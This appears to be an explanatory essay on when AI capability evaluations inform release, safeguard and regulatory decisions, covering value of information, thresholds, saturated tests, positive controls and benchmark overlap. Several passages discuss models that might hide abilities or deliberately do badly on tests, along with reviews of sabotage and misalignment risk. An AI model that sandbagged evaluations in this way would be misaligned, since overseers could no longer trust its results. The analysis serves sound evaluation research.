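| Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared | Correct results overall | Chance of danger after a clear result | Payoff of plain release after a clear result | Value of the test |
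|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.60 |
| 99% | 50% | 55% | 0.2% | 9.5 | 1.59 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.2% | 7.4 | 1.18 |
| 60% | 90% | 87% | 4.7% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 10% | −11.0 | 0 |

The test in the last row clears every model. It is right 90% of the time because 90% of models are safe, but nobody learns anything from it. The test that catches 60% of dangerous models is informative, since a clear result cuts the chance of danger by more than half, to 4.7%. That is still too high for plain release, so the test is worth nothing here.

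A test's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value. The test that is right only 55% of the time is worth more than the one that is right 90% of the time. It raises many false alarms, but each loses only 4 points, the difference between releasing a safe model with safeguards and without them. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards loses 206 points compared with releasing it with them.

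### What makes a result strong enough

Whether a test can change a choice depends partly on what the decision-maker believed beforehand. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule doctors have for this. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out two probabilities of disease for each test, and the test is useful only if the patient's probability before testing falls between them. Below the lower one, the doctor should not treat the patient even after a positive result, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat even after a negative result.

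In the release example, the test that is right 90% of the time is useful if the chance of danger beforehand is between about 0.2% and 15%. The test that catches 60% of dangerous models is useful between about 0.3% and 4%, so it would have been worth running on an earlier model with a 3% chance of danger. As models improve, developers have more reason to expect danger, and a result that detects none may no longer justify plain release, which can happen well before the test's scores reach their maximum.

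The decision-maker must also be uncertain about the result. Even if researchers already know that a model can do something, a demonstration can still inform an official who doubts it. The next section discusses the separate question of whether the models being tested have to score differently.

A result should change a choice only if it reflects the capability being tested. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of a capability already presupposes a theory of what being capable means. In the release example, the assumed catch rate depends on such a theory. If a dangerous model refuses the test questions and the grader counts refusals as failures, the test clears the model. A builder who assumes a 90% catch rate without checking for this could value the test at 1.18 when its true value is zero. Using the test could even do harm, because the developer would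 trust results that clear the model when it should ignore them.

Catch rates also depend on where the tasks are. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests in which each test can reveal a particular level of danger. Evaluators take the highest level that any test reveals, which is a lower limit on how dangerous the model is. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is:

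chance of detection = 1 − exp(−r × d)

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests, and d is how far past the threshold the model is. With r = 1, the tests detect a model half a unit past the threshold only 39% of the time, and a model two units past it 86% of the time. In the release example, a test that clears 90% of safe models has to detect at least 84% of dangerous ones to be useful. These tests would reach that rate only for models at least 1.85 units past the threshold. A developer that wants to detect a model soon after it crosses the threshold needs many sensitive tests just above it.

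Finally, someone has to be able to act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves that evaluating a deployed agent has no value if the firm cannot make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. The evaluation also has no value if repairs are free and the firm has enough staff to make all of them, because it will repair everything anyway. Similarly, a test does not help a developer choose safeguards if it will use the same ones whatever the test shows.

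Results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings. The agent's reliability changed even between recorded updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about its current reliability was as large as the biggest change they saw from an update. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts, but a firm that tests such an agent once a year is probably relying on outdated evidence for most of the year.

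### Subtracting cost and delay

A test with a positive value may not be worth building. Suppose each point in the release example is worth $100,000, so the test's 1.18 points are worth $118,000 per model. Based on figures from earlier sections, building 77 long tasks at $2,000 each costs $154,000, and running six attempts at each task costs about $22,000 per model. If testing delays the release by two weeks and each week costs $20,000, the delay adds $40,000.

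The developer would lose $98,000 by building the suite for a single model. If it can reuse the suite, it gains $56,000 per model after running costs and delay, and recovers the cost of building it with the third model. This assumes that the developer faces the same decision with the third model. If the chance of danger has risen above 15% by then, a clear result will no longer justify plain release, and the developer won't recover the cost.

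The developer can lose less from delay by releasing the model with safeguards immediately and removing them if the result shows they aren't needed. It then gives up only the extra benefit of releasing without safeguards during the two weeks. Building the evaluation suite before the model is ready also reduces the loss from delay.

A cheap, partial answer is sometimes a better purchase than a complete one. In a 1968 paper in the same collection as Howard's, James Matheson compared the value and cost of different ways to reduce uncertainty about the firm's costs in the bidding problem. Without more information, the firm expected a profit of $281,250. Perfect knowledge of its costs would have added about $10,400 to that expected profit, but the prototype needed to get it cost $20,000. A complete analysis added $3,472 and cost $3,000. The best option was three random samples from a simulation,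 which added $2,270 and cost $1,450. A pilot evaluation can likewise be the best purchase, even if the full version would be more accurate.

Prices also help a team compare evaluations that serve different decisions. Some decision theorists instead measure the value of information as an increase in expected utility, which can account for risk aversion. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that when two sources of information serve different decisions, this measure can rank them in the opposite order from the highest price worth paying for each. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if the decision-maker is risk-neutral, so departments that report values to a common budget should all use prices.

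### Which decisions evaluations serve

The evidence a decision-maker needs depends on the choice. These are the main decisions that capability evaluations inform.

| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence needed | A result that could change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Companies and other users | Success, reliability and cost on the user's own work | A cheaper model does the work equally well |
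| Choosing a training method | Developers | Which method will be better at full size | The favoured method falls behind as models grow |
| Release | Developers | Whether the model is below a capability threshold, with few dangerous models missed | The model passes tasks just above the threshold |
| Safeguards | Developers | How much the model helps a realistic attacker | Novices with the model succeed where others fail |
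| Regulation | Legislators and regulators | How the capability could lead to harm, and what the law could do about it | A danger appears that current rules do not cover |
| Forecasting | Governments, researchers and investors | Comparable results over several years | Progress is faster than existing plans assume |

A company choosing a model needs results from work like its own. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that capability benchmarks don't show organisations what happens when people use a system at work, such as whether it saves effort or moves it to another part of the process. But a company can't test everything. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes testing each model's underlying abilities and comparing them with what each job requires.

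A company choosing between two models does not always need a statistically significant difference. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, and the difference could easily be chance. If the buses are otherwise alike, the statistician should still take the first, because there is no time to collect more data. Similarly, if two models score 80% and 83% on 200 tasks and cost the same, a company that must pick one today should pick the second. If the company had no earlier reason to favour either, the second has about a 78% chance of being better. Paying for more tasks makes sense only if a wrong choice would be expensive.

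Developers who use small models to choose a training method need the ranking of those models to hold at full size, which Heineman and colleagues called decision accuracy. A test can predict that ranking correctly without showing whether any of the models is good enough to release.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluation builders to identify the decision and the people who will use the results before designing any tasks. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that could help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the builders can leave out attacks on them.

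Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the threshold during design, so that they don't argue about what it means after seeing the score. If a developer can reinterpret the threshold whenever a model crosses it, no result is certain to change a decision.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, requires stronger evidence because the developer cannot take them back and users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of its recommended approaches for testing such models, and most met none.

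To choose safeguards, a developer needs to know how much a model adds to what people can already do. The most direct test is a human uplift study, which randomly gives some participants access to the model and compares their results with those of the others. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these studies increasingly inform decisions about AI, though the 16 practitioners interviewed described problems at every stage. RAND, the US research organisation that published the report, also published *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (Wei, 2025), a talk that ranks four kinds of evaluation. Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks and uplift studies, with each step more realistic and more expensive than the last.

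For regulation, Wei recommends starting with what policymakers can do. RAND asks whether demonstrating a capability would lead them to pay attention and act, for example through export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. This may mean testing a capability that fits officials' existing concerns, even if it is not the most worrying one. Wei also recommends tying scores to a specific account of how harm could happen and to a risk threshold. Otherwise, officials may see a series of small increases and miss how large the total increase is.

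This approach makes a result more likely to lead to action, but an action adds to the value of information only if it is better than what would have happened otherwise. An evaluation chosen for its power to alarm could prompt a bad rule. Starting from existing powers also favours dangers that governments already know how to handle. Wei partly addresses this by including promising new policies as well as existing ones.

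A regulator that requires companies to run tests has to justify the burden. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate serious risks, and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with cheap tests that make the task easier than it would be in reality. A model that clearly fails these tests is unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Success is only a weak sign of danger, but it is a reason to run more realistic tests.

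Mougan and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can find security flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is simple and cheap to run because it points models to the code that contains a planted flaw. If a model does well, a regulator could then require BountyBench, which more closely resembles professional security work, or CyberGym, which is larger and more expensive. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled method yet for weighing the information a test provides against its burden.

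In the release example, a follow-up test has to be stronger than it first appears. The first test catches 99% of dangerous models and clears half of the safe ones, so an alarm from it raises the chance of danger from 10% to 18%. A clear result from a test that is right 90% of the time can justify plain release only if the chance of danger beforehand is no more than 15%, so it could not do so after that alarm. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, a second test that catches 95% of dangerous models would be enough.

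Forecasters need tests that stay comparable over time. They can often accept errors that would be too large for a release decision. For example, the errors in METR's time horizons affect their growth rate much less than their level.

### When payoffs and users are unknown

All these calculations need numbers that nobody knows. The 10% chance of danger and the payoff of −200 are invented, and a developer's own figures would be largely guesses. A developer that wants a plain release could choose figures that favour it. Estimates disagree even in medicine, which has far more data. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations suggest that doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis of the lungs when its probability is above 2% to 3%, but most doctors give a threshold between 20% and 50% when asked directly.

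Rough ranges can still be enough to reject a test. Vickers and colleagues describe two models for predicting prostate cancer, meant to help men with a suspicious blood test decide whether to have a biopsy. The models were better than giving every man a biopsy only for men who would refuse one unless their risk of cancer was above 30%. Few men would require so high a risk, so doctors could reject both models without knowing each man's exact preference. In *Application of GRADE*, a panel writing medical guidelines used its members' estimated thresholds to work out how accurate a test would have to be.

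The same check works in the release example. If the chance of danger is 10%, the test that catches 60% of dangerous models is worthless whenever the payoff from releasing one is −75 or worse. People who disagree about whether that payoff is −100 or −1,000 can still agree not to build the test.

They will find it harder to agree about the test that is right 90% of the time. It is worth 2.18 points if the payoff is −100, 1.18 if it is −200, and nothing if it is worse than about −318. The answer depends on which payoff they guess, and more arithmetic will not help. The test that catches 99% of dangerous models keeps some value until the payoff falls to about −1,800. When the possible harm is very uncertain, a test that rarely misses danger is a safer choice, even if it raises many false alarms.

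The calculation also assumes that the decision-maker has listed all the relevant actions and outcomes. *value of information four examples*, a LessWrong post by a graduate student in operations research, notes that this assumption often fails when the hard part is finding the options. Before researching a question, people can't predict the results well. Early evaluations of a new capability often have this problem, since they may reveal a danger or a use that nobody had listed.

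Many evaluations are also useful to people the builders didn't have in mind. METR built its tasks to measure how well models work on their own, and Fithian later used the results to study whether task length is a good measure of difficulty. Counting only the first use would have undervalued the data.

If one test's results are just a noisier version of another's, the less noisy test is at least as useful for every possible decision, so builders can prefer it without knowing who will use it. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s. For example, if two tests both clear 90% of safe models, the one that catches 90% of dangerous models is at least as useful to everyone as the one that catches 60%.

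Which of two tests is better usually depends on who will use the result. The developer in the example is better off with the test that catches 99% of dangerous models. But a regulator might ban a model only if the chance of danger were above 40%. An alarm from that test raises the chance to 18%, while an alarm from the test that is right 90% of the time raises it to 50%. The developer's preferred test therefore could not change the regulator's decision. A team that doesn't know which of them will use its results cannot choose between the tests by calculating the value of information. It has to judge which users are more likely, or publish the scores for individual tasks so that each user can set their own pass mark.

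## Must models differ for an evaluation to matter?

Evaluation builders often drop tasks that every model passes or every model fails, because such tasks cannot rank anything. It is a short step from there to the view that an evaluation has no bearing on decisions if all models score the same on it. On that view, a team should never pay for a test that all current models fail, or keep one that they all pass. The argument has four steps:

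1. A result is informative only if it could have come out differently.
2. If all models get the same score, the result could not have come out differently.
3. An uninformative result cannot change a decision.
4. Therefore, an evaluation on which models do not differ is not decision relevant.

### What identical scores show

A result is informative only if it could have come out differently. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025, may not have met this condition. People planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and Anthropic compared those who had the model's help with a baseline group who had only the internet. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the baseline score was 25% and that Anthropic set the threshold for significant added risk at five times the baseline, which would be 125%. Anthropic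 did not publish the range of possible scores, so the scale may have gone above 100%. If it stopped there, no model could have reached the threshold, however capable it was.

It is also true that an uninformative result gives nobody a good reason to change a decision, although people sometimes act on one anyway.

The result of an evaluation can be uncertain in advance even if every model gets the same score. Suppose three developers have trained similar models, and a team thinks there is a 50% chance that all three can plan a dangerous experiment and a 50% chance that none can. The models will get the same result either way, but the team will learn whether to ask for safeguards on all of them or on none.

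Statistics has an exact way to put this. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and take a model at random from the group. Before the test, the variance of its result has two parts:

uncertainty about the result = expected spread among the models + uncertainty about their average

In the example, the total is 0.25, and all of it is uncertainty about the average because the spread is zero. If the team instead knew that exactly half of a group would pass, but not which half, the total would still be 0.25, but all of it would come from the spread. A test can resolve either kind of uncertainty, but the argument from variation is based only on the spread.

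Evaluators often have no group of models to compare. Ho and Berg found that outsiders rarely know how one developer's model performs on another developer's biology tests, except for saturated public benchmarks. A developer that runs a private test on one new model cannot measure how scores vary between models, but it can still learn whether the model needs safeguards.

A team has to decide whether to build a test before it has the scores, so the decision should be judged by how sure the team was of the results at that point. This is easy to forget once five models have failed, because their failure can then look inevitable.

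### When the decision compares models

Differences between models' scores matter when someone has to rank the models. If two models cost the same and both pass every task, the test gives a company no reason to prefer either. Forecasters also can't tell from the test whether progress has continued when one model after another scores 99%.

A tie can still help a buyer choose between models if they differ in price. Suppose a company pays $10 a job for a strong model and tests a $2 model. Both pass 180 of 200 tasks drawn from the company's own work. Switching would save $800 per hundred jobs. With only 200 tasks, the cheaper model could still be about six percentage points worse, at 95% confidence, which would mean six more failures per hundred jobs. Even with that gap, switching saves money if a failure costs the company less than about $130. The tie would then change the company's decision,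 because it had expected the cheaper model to do worse.

Comparisons between models can also remain useful when a test has errors that make it unreliable for judging a fixed level, as the faulty FrontierMath problems showed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives another example, from tests of model behavior. Some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the tests overstated how often those models would ignore them. But models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing them.

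Weak elicitation can have the same effect. If it lowers every model's score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that could have scored 60% would score 40% and appear safe to a developer that has to act at 50%.

### When the decision depends on a threshold

A developer with a capability threshold needs to know which side of it a model falls on. The answer is just as useful if other models fall on the same side. The table shows what different patterns of results mean for the two kinds of decision.

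| Result | Which model is more capable? | Which models are below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| All fail a realistic test | No answer | Probably all of them, if the test can detect the capability |
| All pass an easy test | No answer | Unknown, so the developer needs a harder test or safeguards |
| All pass a realistic test | No answer | Probably none, so all of them need safeguards |
| Some pass a realistic test | Those that pass | Possibly those that fail |

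thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post that quotes OpenAI's safety report, shows that two models released in November 2026, the flagship Astra and the cheaper Sol, both met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet to both. The value of the tests depended on how sure OpenAI already was that the models would meet those thresholds, and the matching results don't show how sure it was. If it was already sure, the tests could change little.

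When every model fails, the result may support a rule-out, the conclusion that the models lack the capability. Suppose a model fails all 20 independent tasks in a valid test. The 95% upper bound on its success rate p is the rate at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

If five models all fail, the bound is 14% for each of them. Whether that is low enough depends on how someone could use the model. An attacker who gets one try would have at most a 14% chance of success, but one who gets ten tries and can recognise a success would have up to a 78% chance of at least one. To keep the chance over ten tries to 14%, the success rate per try must be below about 1.5%, and showing that takes 200 failures in a row. A team should therefore decide what success rate would be dangerous before it decides how many tasks to build.

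A rule-out also holds only for a limited time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that developers often rely on weaker, related abilities appearing first as a warning. This fails if models progress from the weaker ability to the dangerous one before the next test, or if both appear together. A model that fails every task by a wide margin gives more reassurance about its successor than one that nearly passes, but neither result establishes what the successor can do.

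When every model passes a realistic test, evaluators may be justified in concluding that all of them have the capability (a "rule-in"), and all of them may then need safeguards. That decision usually depends on the result of a human uplift study, not on the gap between models. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and 40% complete it with help from any one of three models, then each model quadruples the success rate even though the three are tied.

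*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* considers the case where people often succeed both with and without AI. That would be worrying, but safeguards on the model would probably do little to reduce the danger, because people could manage without the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise recommends tests with clear controls and realistic conditions. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies highest, as Wei does, but still gives tests of the models themselves an important place.

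Uplift studies have influenced what developers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited worrying results from them as a reason for the company's strict biological filters, in a reply to a critic reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He acknowledged that the filters block a significant amount of harmless work and that competitors use this against Anthropic. These drawbacks are a reason to want tests that can identify safe models as well as dangerous ones.

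### What a pass on an easy test can show

A proxy is an easier task that stands in for a dangerous one, like the cheap tests that Mougan and colleagues suggest running first. If a model fails the proxy, a developer may be able to rule the danger out. Passing an easy proxy doesn't show that the model is dangerous, only that the developer can't use that result to rule the danger out.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and every dangerous model passes the proxy. If 60% of safe models also pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to about 16%. If models improve until 95% of safe ones pass, a pass raises it only to 10.5%. A failure would still show that the model is safe, but the chance of a failure is now below 5%. The proxy has become nearly useless because its result is nearly certain, even if the team tests only one model.

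Ho and Berg found this pattern in biology when they reviewed the published tests of eight AI developers in June 2025. Question sets that a program can grade made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most widely used public benchmarks were already largely saturated. Ho and Berg consider low scores on such tests reassuring but high scores highly ambiguous. Making a weapon may also take physical skills that people learn only by practice, and laboratories that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

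Low scores on some proxy tests are weak evidence even for ruling out a danger. ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors that its builders inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. A model could therefore fail ProtocolQA and still help an attacker who has the correct procedure.

The Virology Capabilities Test is more demanding. It covers practical problems in virus laboratories, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at the time, at 43.8%. Anthropic called the test saturated in its Claude 4 report because its models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since scores were still far from perfect.

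They were right about the word, because a test with that much headroom can still rank models. But a developer that treats expert performance as the limit for a rule-out gains little from the remaining headroom. Once its model has passed the experts, the developer can no longer use the test to clear it, and a score of 60% would lead to the same safeguards as a score of 44%.

A developer may act because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as pandemic viruses. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the safeguards are also required if the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below this threshold.

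Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. It could not rule out that Opus 4 did, so it activated them without establishing that the model had reached the threshold. It could act at once because it had already started preparing the safeguards for future models, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The measures included filters on what users could ask and more than 100 security controls to prevent model theft. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests cleared Opus 4. Ho and Berg thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build such weapons, but still considered the decision largely justified.

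Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons. That difference probably helped to alert the company. But Anthropic's rule depends on how close each model is to a threshold, regardless of how other models perform. If Sonnet 3.7 had performed as well as Opus 4, the rule would have required the same safeguards for both.

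### Tests that nothing has ever passed

A better reason to want models to differ is that a test no model has ever passed may be unable to detect the capability at all, since a broken task can produce the same scores as a hard one.

In the release example from the previous section, the developer thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, and would release it without safeguards only if that chance fell below about 1.9%. Suppose dangerous models pass a working test 90% of the time and safe ones never do, but there is a 50% chance that the test is broken and fails every model. After the model fails, the chance of danger is still 5.8%, so the developer must keep the safeguards. If the developer could first become 95% sure that the test works, the same failure would reduce the chance of danger to 1.6%, and releasing without safeguards would become the better choice.

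Testing more models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten models each have a separate 10% chance of being dangerous, and all ten score zero. A working test would probably have caught at least one dangerous model, so the chance that the test is broken rises from 50% to 72%. Each zero is then less reassuring, because the chance that any particular model is dangerous is 7.5%, compared with 5.8% after a single zero. The effect is weaker if the models are so alike that probably all or none of them are dangerous, because ten zeros from a working test are then less surprising.

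Laboratories handle this problem with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance they are looking for. If the test misses it, they don't trust the test's other negative results. For an AI evaluation, the control can be a person or a model that passes.

If a person passes, that shows that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts correct work. This is weaker evidence when experts often fail, as they do on the virology test. It also doesn't show that a model can use the tools in the environment. A pass by another model does show this, provided the model did the task honestly and had not seen the answer. The argument from variation is right in this respect, because when some models pass and others fail, the passes serve as a positive control.

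Before any ordinary model passes an evaluation, a team can train one on similar tasks until it succeeds, and then check that the evaluation registers the success. Barnett and Thiergart discuss such training as a way to reveal abilities that a model might otherwise hide. The training requires examples of the skill, so it cannot help with attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It also produces a model that is good at something dangerous, and the developer must then protect that model from theft. For some capabilities it would be wiser to train the model on a harmless task that uses the same tools and grader.

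A positive control shows that a test can detect a capability in one case, but testers may still miss it in another. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. The test had a working grader, and those few successes proved that a model could pass, but the result still greatly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo. According to Barnett and Thiergart, after a project called Naptime gave it a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

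Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations can establish the least a model can do but never the most. If so, no set of failures would justify ruling out a capability. They make an exception in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators need to find only what an attacker could find. A developer can give its testers versions of the model without safety training, and more computing power than most attackers have. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. The exception also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that testers never found or deliberately do badly on the tests.

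Their objection rules out claims of certainty. Most release decisions need less than that, such as a chance of danger below 1.9%, and strong elicitation with good controls can support a figure like that for a particular group of attackers. Such a figure is much harder to defend for a model that may be hiding what it can do, because a control that cooperates with the test reveals little about such a model.

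### When low risk depends on limited ability

Evidence that a model lacks a capability can be an important part of the case that its risk is low. In an independent 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that the tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

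By February 2026, evidence of limited ability was harder to get. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its models could automate AI research. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of the staff could disagree, and colleagues who use the same model for the same work may share blind spots. In its original review of Anthropic's report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

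The next report, in August, had the same difficulty. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, and that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its argument about misalignment starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

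Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

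This reasoning applies even if every developer's models have the same limits. It requires evidence that the models fall short of a fixed level of ability, which a saturated test no longer provides. The more a judgment of low risk depends on limited ability, the more a developer needs tests that its models still fail because they lack that ability.

The answer also depends on which threshold the developer uses. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since the February report, and such a revision can change what a developer must do even if every model's score stays the same.

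### A corrected version of the claim

An evaluation is decision relevant if, before running it, the decision-maker thinks at least two results are possible and would have good reason to act differently depending on the result. Models need to score differently only when the decision depends on how they rank. When the decision depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, identical scores can be enough, provided there is good evidence that a model on the other side of the threshold would have scored differently.

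## Coverage and overlap: which capability adds something new

An evaluation may not be worth building if existing tests already predict its results, even when it separates models clearly and bears on a real decision. Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science often rank models in much the same order, so a team that adds another may get scores it could have guessed. How often this happens depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated across models.

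### How much a new test adds

To measure overlap, a team can give the new test to a group of models and calculate the correlation, r, between their scores on it and their scores on an existing test. If the team then uses the existing scores to predict the new ones, the share of the variance that remains unexplained is:

share left = 1 − r²

A correlation of 0.9 between two tests leaves 19% of the variance in one test's scores unexplained by the other, and a correlation of 0.97 leaves about 6%. If the team predicts from several tests at once, r² is the share of the variance that those tests explain together.

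A small share of unexplained variance can still mean a noticeable error in points, because variance is a squared quantity. Suppose scores on the new test have a standard deviation of 10 points. With a correlation of 0.9, the typical prediction error is 10 × √0.19, or 4.4 points. With a correlation of 0.97, it is 2.4 points.

An error of 4.4 points matters more when the prediction is close to the threshold for a decision. If a developer must act when a model scores 50% or higher and the prediction is 60%, the model has only about a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold, so running the test would rarely change the decision. If the prediction is 52%, the chance is about one in three, and the test may be worth running even though it overlaps heavily with tests the developer already has.

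Estimating the correlation precisely takes more models than most teams can test in a pilot. If ten models give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98, so the share of variance left unexplained could be anywhere from 5% to 61%. With 30 models, the range would still be 9% to 36%. Before building a test, a team therefore has to rely mostly on what researchers have found about benchmarks in general.

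### The evidence for one general factor

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to express a model's general ability as a single number. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it puts scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale, which lets Epoch AI keep tracking a trend after individual benchmarks saturate.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the index works. It uses the formula from item response theory, but with a whole benchmark in place of a single task:

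expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Evaluators can also use the formula to tell whether a result is surprising. WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, so a model with an index of 150 should score about 59%. A score of 60% adds almost no information beyond the index, but a score of 40% means the model may have a weakness that the index does not capture.

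Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and cites their high agreement as the reason for using a single index. Some of these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time. The index itself correlates strongly with nearly all the benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that this is partly because they are its inputs.

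Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the general factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions that account for most of the differences in a set of scores, and compares the sizes of those dimensions with those from random data. One dimension was large, a second was of borderline significance, and the rest were small enough to be noise. Models that score high on the second dimension are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI named this dimension "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models.

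This analysis can detect only abilities that affect several benchmarks. If just one benchmark tests practical virology, a model's special skill in it will look like an odd score on that benchmark, which is hard to tell from noise. The result is good evidence that another general coding or science benchmark would add little, but much weaker evidence about a capability that nobody has tested yet.

Researchers have also disagreed about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* compares two studies from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found only one. It attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests, which may not be diverse enough to show how models' abilities are organised.

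### Why similar tests can disagree

If one factor explained all the differences in models' benchmark scores, every benchmark would rank models in the same order. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compares the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time.

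Tests of the same subject did not reliably agree more than tests of different subjects. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55 with each other, but an average of 0.64 with the common-sense benchmarks. This is only one pair of tests, but it suggests that subject may be a poor guide to whether a new test would repeat an existing one.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had been trained more for certain tests, so they trained every model on examples from each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs. A single factor now accounted for 86% of the variance in scores.

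Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies, including one by Ruan and colleagues in 2024, also found a dominant factor in the scores of models that were not first trained on each task. This factor rises with the computing power used in training. The studies also found smaller factors that nobody could clearly interpret, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these may reflect how much each model had already been trained for particular tasks.

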